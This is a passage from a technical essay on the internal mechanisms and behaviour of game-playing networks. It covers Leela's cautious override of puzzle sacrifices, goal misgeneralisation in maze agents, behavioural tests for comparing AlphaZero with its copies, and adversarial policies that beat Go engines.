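T82 replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of the overridden puzzles. In a separate, more general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the overridden solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those that T82 solved. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they measured which chess concepts each layer's moves promote. For a concept $c$, such as king safety, and a position $s$, they calculated

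$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s readout gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. The concepts came from Stockfish 8's evaluation formula. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

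This shift alone is weak evidence of excessive caution, because the later layers are also much better at chess. The final layer, which overrides many of the solutions, adds about 600 rating points. Safe moves may be the right ones in most positions.

The team therefore changed the preference directly, a technique called *steering*. They computed the average gradient $G$ of the full network's concept preference with respect to layer $\ell$'s activations, which is the direction that raises the preference fastest. Then they shifted the activations along it:

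$$h' = h + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h\rVert}\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

Here $\overline{\lVert h\rVert}$ is the average length of the activations, so $\alpha = -0.5$ moves them against the preference by half that length. The gradients came from ordinary positions, not puzzles.

Steering at layer 13 against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 overridden puzzles. In the general set, T82 solved 519 more puzzles with this steering but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

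With the same steering, T82 also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the overridden ones. These rates imply that about 280 of the 519 newly solved puzzles had been overridden and about 240 had not been solved at any layer. So besides restoring lost solutions, steering makes T82 bolder in general, which helps on puzzles because so many of the answers are sacrifices. The higher rate for overridden puzzles still supports the explanation that caution suppressed their solutions. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism behind the caution.

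### A preference or an expectation?

The overriding goes against the trained objective, because the training search nearly always favours the correct move in these puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13's probabilities were closer to the training target than the final layer's were.

It is tempting to conclude that T82 knows it can win and declines to. The value head seems to support this, since it nearly always rates the correct move above T82's own choice. But in that comparison the value head sees the board after the move. Its average predictions for the puzzle position itself are quite different:

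| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The value head also usually misses the win before the move is played. In the rook puzzle, it gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 97.9% after it. Because the two heads tend to miss the same wins, T82 may be underestimating the sacrifice rather than preferring safety to winning.

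A network that aimed only at the result could behave this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of sacrifice is the best move in one position out of 50, so the odds are 1 to 49. Look-ahead then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the sacrifice works as if it doesn't. The odds become 20 to 49, or a probability of 29%, so the quiet move is still more likely to be best. If steering multiplied the odds by five, the probability would rise to 67% and the network would choose the sacrifice. Steering would therefore recover the solution whether the caution was a preference or a reasonable expectation about which moves usually work. Sandmann and colleagues' term, "safety priors", fits an expectation better.

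Researchers could distinguish an expectation from a preference using overridden puzzles in which the value head already predicts a win before the move. Evidence that strong should outweigh an expectation, so if T82 still chose quiet moves that throw away the win, that would be better evidence of a preference.

### Would AlphaZero's network be as cautious?

AlphaZero's reputation for daring sacrifices comes from games it played with search. With enough search, Leela finds almost all the sacrifices that its network alone misses, so AlphaZero could have earned its reputation even if its network were cautious.

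There are good reasons to expect AlphaZero's network to have some preference for safe moves. Like Leela's, it learned to imitate a search over ordinary games, in which most sacrifices lose. Its objective doesn't reward safety, but neither does Leela's, and Leela's training search even had a small bonus for quick wins. Sandmann and colleagues found overridden solutions in four more Leela networks of different sizes and generations.

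But those networks are all transformers from the same project, and the team ran its causal tests only on T82. In 63.4% of the overridden puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step overrode it. AlphaZero's convolutional network has no such step. Sandmann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effect comes from chess, from where T82 applies its rescaling, or from something more general.

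The training data could also change how much caution a network learns. An AlphaZero run that began to sacrifice successfully would have trained on more positions where sacrifices work, whereas T82 could have learned its caution from games played by a network that was already cautious. AlphaZero's network is therefore probably somewhat cautious about sacrifices, but there is little reason to expect the same amount of caution or the same late override as in T82.

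The layer-by-layer readout would be easier on AlphaZero than on T82. If the contribution of a later block is zero, that block computes

$$\mathbf{z}^l = \operatorname{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1}) = \mathbf{z}^{l-1}$$

because the activations are already non-negative. Researchers could therefore pass any block's activations straight to the policy head. Only DeepMind can do this with AlphaZero, but outsiders could do it with the convolutional T30 networks. To test the effect of data, they could also train two networks of this design, one on games with many successful sacrifices and one on games with few. If the amount of overriding depended heavily on the mixture, nobody could estimate AlphaZero's caution without its training games, which DeepMind has not released.

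### Same reward, different aims

Work on simpler games shows how strongly training data can affect what an agent aims at. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, an arcade game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

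Watching the agents in their training levels could not have revealed the problem. For two possible aims $R$ and $R'$ and observed behaviour $\tau$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(R \mid \tau)}{\Pr(R' \mid \tau)} = \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid R)}{\Pr(\tau \mid R')} \cdot \frac{\Pr(R)}{\Pr(R')}$$

If both aims lead to the same behaviour, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the observer learns nothing about which aim the agent has. Likewise, if the safest move in an AlphaZero game is also the best one, the observer can't tell from that move whether AlphaZero is being cautious.

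Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The closer the cheese was to the point where the two routes split, the more likely the mouse was to go to the cheese.

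Eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the cheese's location. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the mouse's preferred move in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both. Setting a single activation to a high value often drew the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, though it ignored some locations. The channels thus hold a possible target, but whether the mouse pursues it depends on a preference they don't fully determine.

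To measure how much contrary evidence an agent needs in training, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share $\alpha$ of training levels in which the intended aim and a substitute require different behaviour. If scores range from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score can therefore leave the substitute in place whenever $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$.

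| Game | Substitute aim | Share of revealing levels that prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. A copy trained with the same reward as the original, but on slightly different levels, could therefore learn a different aim.

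Attributing goals to an agent is difficult even with access to its weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that there is still no established method for doing so reliably. It combines behavioural tests with probes on a language model that moves around a grid, and concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals.

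### Are goals less stable than plans?

The maze results suggest that an agent's planning mechanism is separate from its aims. Any agent that has to solve hard levels needs a way to work out a route, so the reward favours planning throughout training. The reward favours one aim over another only in levels where they conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of reward, a more accurate model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. A copy could therefore share the original's planning mechanism but not its aims.

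The evidence that agents' aims depend on the training data is much stronger than the evidence that they depend on the random seed. Langosco and colleagues report that each of their agents' mistaken aims was consistent across seeds. Mini and colleagues found mostly similar patterns in over a dozen networks, even though the region where the cheese appeared in training varied. AlphaZero's choice between two defences to the Ruy Lopez did vary between runs, but the two moves are about equally good, so training would have rewarded them about equally.

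How an agent represents its plans also depends on the task. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent represents the direction from which it will step onto each square, but they found little evidence of this in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. The Pac-Man agent still seemed to form plans, but to represent them differently.

Chess leaves less room for mistaken aims than a maze does, because a game has one fixed result and an opponent who benefits from every error. A network that valued material above winning would soon meet opponents who gave up pieces to checkmate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for single-player levels. If an adversary always chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, training to within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum produces an agent that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture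 of levels. In their experiments, imperfect versions of this adversary usually, but not always, prevented the wrong aim with fewer levels that distinguished it from the right one.

Self-play only partly resembles this. The opponent is another copy of the same network, so it may share the weakness it would need to exploit, and it tries to win rather than to find the positions that best reveal weaknesses. T82 had even less protection against weaknesses, because its training games did not change in response to its mistakes. Its overridden puzzles show that a harmful tendency can persist in chess if the positions that expose it are rare enough. Style can also vary wherever several moves lead to the same result.

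Learned preferences seem to depend more on training data than planning does, though less so in chess than in mazes. A claim that AlphaZero's network values winning positions requires little evidence from Leela, but a claim about the network's risk preference requires evidence from AlphaZero itself.

Sokoban falls in between. It has no opponent, and every training level has four boxes, so an agent could in principle learn to stop after placing four. DeepMind's agent still solved nearly as many levels when they had seven boxes, so it had not learned to do that. This result comes from the original agent, so we don't need to infer it from a copy.

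Outsiders could directly compare how stable goals and plans are by retraining the Sokoban agent on levels where all the targets are near one corner, then testing it with the targets elsewhere. If the plan-extension kernels remained but the paths led to the corner, the agent would have kept its planning method and changed its aim. Varying the share of ordinary levels and the seed would show which matters more.

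## Testing by behaviour how closely a copy matches its original

Only DeepMind can look inside AlphaZero's network, but outsiders can compare how AlphaZero and its copies behave. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a set of measured choices, errors and responses that researchers use to judge how alike two agents are.

### What outsiders can observe

Most of the public evidence comes from the full AlphaZero program, including its search. DeepMind's site has 210 of its chess games, and the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues gives the results of 1,200 games against Stockfish, 100 from each of 12 popular openings. Playing White, AlphaZero won 39 of 50 games from the French Defence but only 13 of 50 from the Réti Opening. Outsiders could play Leela against the same version of Stockfish and compare the results for each opening. Similar results would be weak evidence of a close match, because some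 openings suit White whichever engine is playing. The preprint also gives AlphaZero's preferred line in each opening and a graph of its rating against thinking time.

McGrath and colleagues released move trees for openings. Like the probabilities in their paper, these appear to come from the policy head without search. If so, they are among the few public outputs of the network itself, and outsiders can compare them with Leela's probabilities in the same positions. But openings are a poor test of how closely Leela matches AlphaZero, because the move probabilities from AlphaZero's own training runs differed by up to 87 percentage points in one Ruy Lopez position. McGrath and colleagues also warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's preference for opening with 1. d4, because it learned from quick games with added randomness.

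Only the owner of a closed agent can give it new positions, switch off its search or repeat its training. The owner can also play saved networks against each other. In one such match, AlphaZero after 64,000 training steps won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one against the version from 32,000 steps.

### Five measures

Let $p_O(x)$ and $p_C(x)$ be the move probabilities that the original and the copy give in position $x$. *Top-move agreement* is the share of $N$ positions in which both agents favour the same move:

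$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_O(x_i) = \arg\max p_C(x_i)\right]$$

This treats a narrow preference like a strong one. If one network splits its probability 51–49 between two moves and the other splits it 49–51, they count as disagreeing. The average *distance between move distributions* avoids this problem:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{TV}\left(p_O(x_i),\, p_C(x_i)\right)$$

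TV is the total variation distance used earlier to compare AlphaZero's runs. It requires the probabilities themselves, so researchers can't calculate it from game records.

*Puzzle success by difficulty* compares the two agents' success rates in each band of puzzle ratings. Two agents could have the same overall rate even if one misses more easy puzzles.

The *gain from added search* compares an agent's success rate with $n$ simulations, $s_n$, with its rate without search, $s_0$:

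$$G_n = \log\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} - \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The formula uses log odds because an agent that already solves 95% of puzzles can gain at most five percentage points.

The last measure is *shared errors*. Within each difficulty band, researchers calculate

$$E = \frac{\Pr(\text{both fail})}{\Pr(\text{original fails})\,\Pr(\text{copy fails})}$$

If the failures are unrelated, $E = 1$. Without the bands, $E$ would usually exceed 1 because most agents fail hard puzzles. Researchers can also count how often both agents choose the same wrong move, which is less likely to happen by chance than both agents failing.

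None of these numbers means much without a scale. Researchers can turn each measure into a distance $d$, such as $1 - A$ for top-move agreement, and divide the distance between original and copy by the distance between two training runs of the original, $O$ and $O'$:

$$r = \frac{d(O, C)}{d(O, O')}$$

A value of $r$ near 1 means that the copy is about as close to the original as another run would be. For example, if two AlphaZero runs agree on 70% of top moves and Leela agrees with AlphaZero on 62%, then $r = 38/30 \approx 1.27$. To interpret this, we also need to know how often an unrelated engine of similar strength agrees with AlphaZero. If it agreed on 61%, playing strength alone could explain Leela's 62%. If it agreed on only 45%, Leela would be much closer to AlphaZero than playing strength alone explains.

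### How many positions a test needs

Suppose that one Leela network matches AlphaZero's move in 55% of 1,000 positions, and a second matches it in 50% of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1000} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The gap of five points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but does not establish one. Testing both networks on the same 1,000 positions would usually be more sensitive. If the first network alone matched AlphaZero in 10% of those positions and the second alone in 5%, the same gap would be about 4.1 standard errors.

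These calculations assume independent positions, but positions from one game share an opening, an opponent and often a plan. If each game supplies $m$ positions whose results have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of positions is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 games of 50 positions each and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.05, 1,000 positions provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. The gap in the first example is then 1.2 standard errors instead of 2.2. If AlphaZero made 50 moves in each of its 210 published games, those 10,500 positions would be equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones. Researchers can estimate the real uncertainty by resampling whole games instead of single positions.

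Openings add a further problem because the same positions recur across games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied online human games, in which the share of positions that also appeared in other parts of the data fell below 10% by the twentieth half-move. Leaving out the first 20 half-moves would be a reasonable start. Researchers should also leave out forced moves, because any two strong engines would agree on them.

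### AlphaZero and Leela on the same puzzles

The closest available work to a direct comparison comes from DeepMind itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play chess without search and tested them alongside AlphaZero and Leela's T82 network. The AlphaZero version dated from 2020, had 27.6 million parameters and was trained on 44 million games.

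Each engine played in three ways. The policy-only version played the policy head's first choice. The value-only version used the value head to evaluate the position after every legal move and played the move with the best result. The third version ran 400 search simulations per move and played the most visited move.

The test set had 10,000 Lichess puzzles rated from 399 to 2867, and an agent got credit only if it found the whole solution. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament of 11 agents, in which each pair played 400 games from various standard openings.

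| Version | AlphaZero rating | Leela rating | AlphaZero puzzles solved | Leela puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 2292 | 56.1% | 88.6% |
| Value only | 1992 | 2418 | 82.0% | 95.9% |
| 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 | 95.6% | 99.6% |

Leela's rating is 515 points higher than AlphaZero's without search and 388 points higher with it. The reported uncertainty in the ratings is only 16 to 25 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy-only rating and 566 to Leela's, which suggests that AlphaZero depends on search more. The puzzle results suggest the opposite when measured in log odds, because search multiplies AlphaZero's odds of solving a puzzle by about 17 and Leela's by about 32. Which engine gains more from search depends on the scale, so anyone comparing them should choose the scale before seeing the results.

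The policy-only results matter most for the look-ahead findings, which also concern T82 without search. AlphaZero's network might well fail many of the hard puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. If so, an account of how T82 solves those puzzles would not apply to AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's policy head solves more than half of the Lichess puzzles, so it could be looking ahead in easier positions.

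The comparison can't show what causes the gap, because the engines differ in architecture as well as in size and training. T82 is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network and note that its developers had not published full details at the time. They also warn that comparisons between engines have many caveats. Adding an older T30 network to the test would show how much of the gap remains when the architecture is nearly the same.

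The paper breaks down puzzle success by difficulty only for the versions with search, where Leela stays ahead of AlphaZero. It omits three of the five measures entirely: top-move agreement, the distance between move distributions, and the number of errors the engines share. AlphaZero's policy head failed 4,390 puzzles and Leela's failed 1,140. If the failures were unrelated, the two would share about 500, but the totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 1,140. DeepMind could settle this by publishing a list of the puzzles that AlphaZero failed.

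### Recognising a player by its moves

Research on human players offers a more sensitive method. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, 80% of respondents agreed that professionals are recognisable from their moves alone, though experts often disagree about which features matter most.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues started with Maia, a network that predicts human moves and is built on Leela's code, and trained a separate copy further on each player's games. They then identified an unknown player by checking which copy best predicted that player's moves. With 100 games, this method picked the right player out of 400 in 98% of cases. It also worked using only the players' mistakes, or only the later parts of games, where most positions are new.

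A second method needs no separate model for each player. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained one network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, then averaged each player's lists to describe that player. The method identified players from among thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy. The researchers used separate sets of games to describe the known players and to test identification. They could also ignore all moves before a chosen point, because many players can be recognised by the openings they repeat.

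To apply the first method to engines, researchers could take AlphaZero's published games and calculate how well each candidate network predicts its moves:

$$L_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_C(a_i \mid x_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the move that AlphaZero played in position $x_i$. The candidates should include several Leela networks and some unrelated engines, since a stronger network may predict AlphaZero's moves better just because both find good moves.

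A candidate could rank highly without being close to AlphaZero, because the method would select the nearest engine even if none were similar. This problem did not arise in the human studies, where the right player was always among the candidates. DeepMind could solve it by adding a second AlphaZero run to the pool. If the method consistently ranked that run above every Leela network of similar strength, that would mean AlphaZero's training leaves recognisable traits that Leela lacks.

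### Weaknesses that engines share

Agents with equal ratings can have very different weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability*, DeepMind's Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) played a nearly optimal program against a weak one in a simplified form of poker. The strong program won only 30% of what the best possible opponent could have won from the weak one, because it played soundly but didn't look for the weak program's particular mistakes. Researchers can look for such mistakes by training an opponent specifically to beat one agent.

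In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, an open Go engine trained much like AlphaZero. The opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs. It exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring.

Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both open Go programs. These low rates understate how widely the weakness is shared, because the opponent still predicted moves as if it were playing KataGo. After studying its games, a Go expert on the team used the strategy to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, even when the programs searched 100,000 positions per move.

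The weakness also exists in closed engines. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt among the affected systems. Here a finding on an open agent carried over to closed ones, although it concerns behaviour and not internal mechanism.

KataGo's developer suggested that convolutions might be the cause, because they make a network more likely to evaluate groups of stones by local patterns. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong transformer on its own self-play games. The transformer lost 78% of games to a retrained version of the opponent, even with 65,536 simulations per move. The cause is therefore probably the training method these engines share, or something more general about deep learning.

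DeepMind's own AlphaZero-style agents have weaknesses too. Timbers and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero agent for Go and found that an opponent trained to beat it could do so at every search setting they tried. According to Wang and colleagues, in a later version of that study the opponent won 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 simulations. It exploited how the agent handled the end of the game and its scoring. Wang and colleagues had found a similar problem in KataGo without search.

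Timbers and colleagues say their agent is not the AlphaZero of the original paper, and neither Go study lists AlphaZero among the engines it tested for the ring weakness. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' opponent beat an AlphaZero agent trained for 50,000 steps but not one trained for 100,000. They suspect the opponent won too few games to learn from, so the stronger agent may still have had a weakness.

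A shared blunder is usually more informative than a shared good move. Strong engines find good moves because those moves win, however they were trained. When several superhuman engines make a mistake that amateurs avoid, they probably have something in common besides strength. But we cannot use a weakness found in every AlphaZero-style engine to tell which of them is closest to AlphaZero. In the earlier formula, such a weakness raises the base rate $b$ that AlphaZero has it, but not $w$ for any particular copy.

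Small changes in training can also change an agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' opponent beat late versions of KataGo but did poorly against a much earlier one, and an opponent trained against the early version did poorly against the late ones. KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring weakness. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a later network using 32 simulations per move, though further training restored many of its wins. If a copy lacks one of the original's weaknesses, a similarly small difference in training could be the reason.

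### What a match and a mismatch can establish

Two agents in Ruoss and colleagues' results behaved similarly but used different mechanisms. AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6% of the puzzles, and their largest transformer solved 95.4% without any search. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell which agent used a tree search. Their tournament ratings differed by 171 points, so adding measures to a fingerprint makes it better at telling agents apart. But even a perfect match on every test would not show that two agents use the same mechanism.

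A clear mismatch can be more decisive if it concerns behaviour the mechanism should produce. If a mechanism lets Leela solve a type of puzzle that AlphaZero's network consistently fails, AlphaZero either lacks the mechanism or doesn't use it effectively on those puzzles. A difference in opening preferences would be almost no evidence of either.

Differences in strength complicate the comparison, because a weak and a strong version of the same mechanism also behave differently. Leela's developers save networks throughout training, so researchers could choose a T30 network that solves about 56% of the puzzles without search, the same share as AlphaZero's network. Any remaining differences in which puzzles the two networks solve would be easier to interpret.

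### A test that the owner could run

DeepMind's comparison with Leela shows that the owner of a closed agent can test it without releasing its weights. A more informative test could work as follows.

1. Outside researchers choose 10,000 positions, one per game, and 10,000 rated puzzles. They publish a *cryptographic hash* of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. The owner does the same for the agent's weights, so neither side can make substitutions later.
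2. Both sides agree on the measures, the size of difference that counts as a mismatch, and how to calculate the uncertainty.
3. The owner runs the original and at least three more training runs of it. Outsiders run the copies, including one of similar strength, and several unrelated engines. Every agent receives the full game history if its network uses one.
4. Each agent plays without search, then with 400 and 800 simulations. The random noise used in training stays off.
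5. The owner returns each agent's move probabilities, values and chosen moves. If that is too much to release, the owner can run an agreed program that returns only the scores, and let an auditor repeat a sample.

The comparison should report every pair of training runs separately, because an average would hide a split like the one in the Ruy Lopez.

Once the extra runs exist, the comparison takes little computation. Ruoss and colleagues measured 293 milliseconds per move for AlphaZero with 400 simulations on one of Google's AI chips, so 10,000 positions would take about 49 minutes. Competitors could also learn little of use from the results. Outputs for 20,000 positions would be far too few to reconstruct AlphaZero's network, whose original training sampled about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 steps of 4,096).

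The owner could test for look-ahead more directly with pairs of positions that differ by one piece. In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and later gives checkmate on h4, researchers could add a black piece that guards h4 but leaves the sacrifice legal, then compare the fall in the sacrifice's log odds with the effect of adding the same piece elsewhere. If AlphaZero's network kept favouring the sacrifice across many such pairs, it would probably not be using the later move to choose the first. A sharp fall would be weaker evidence for look-ahead, because the network might only have learned that such sacrifices fail when a piece guards that square.

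The same procedure would work for the other closed agents, with different tests. The Sokoban agent's owner could use the Cutoff levels described earlier, which would be a more specific test than the overall gain from thinking steps. MuZero's owner could run the illegal-move test proposed earlier, and would not have to reveal the network's hidden states.
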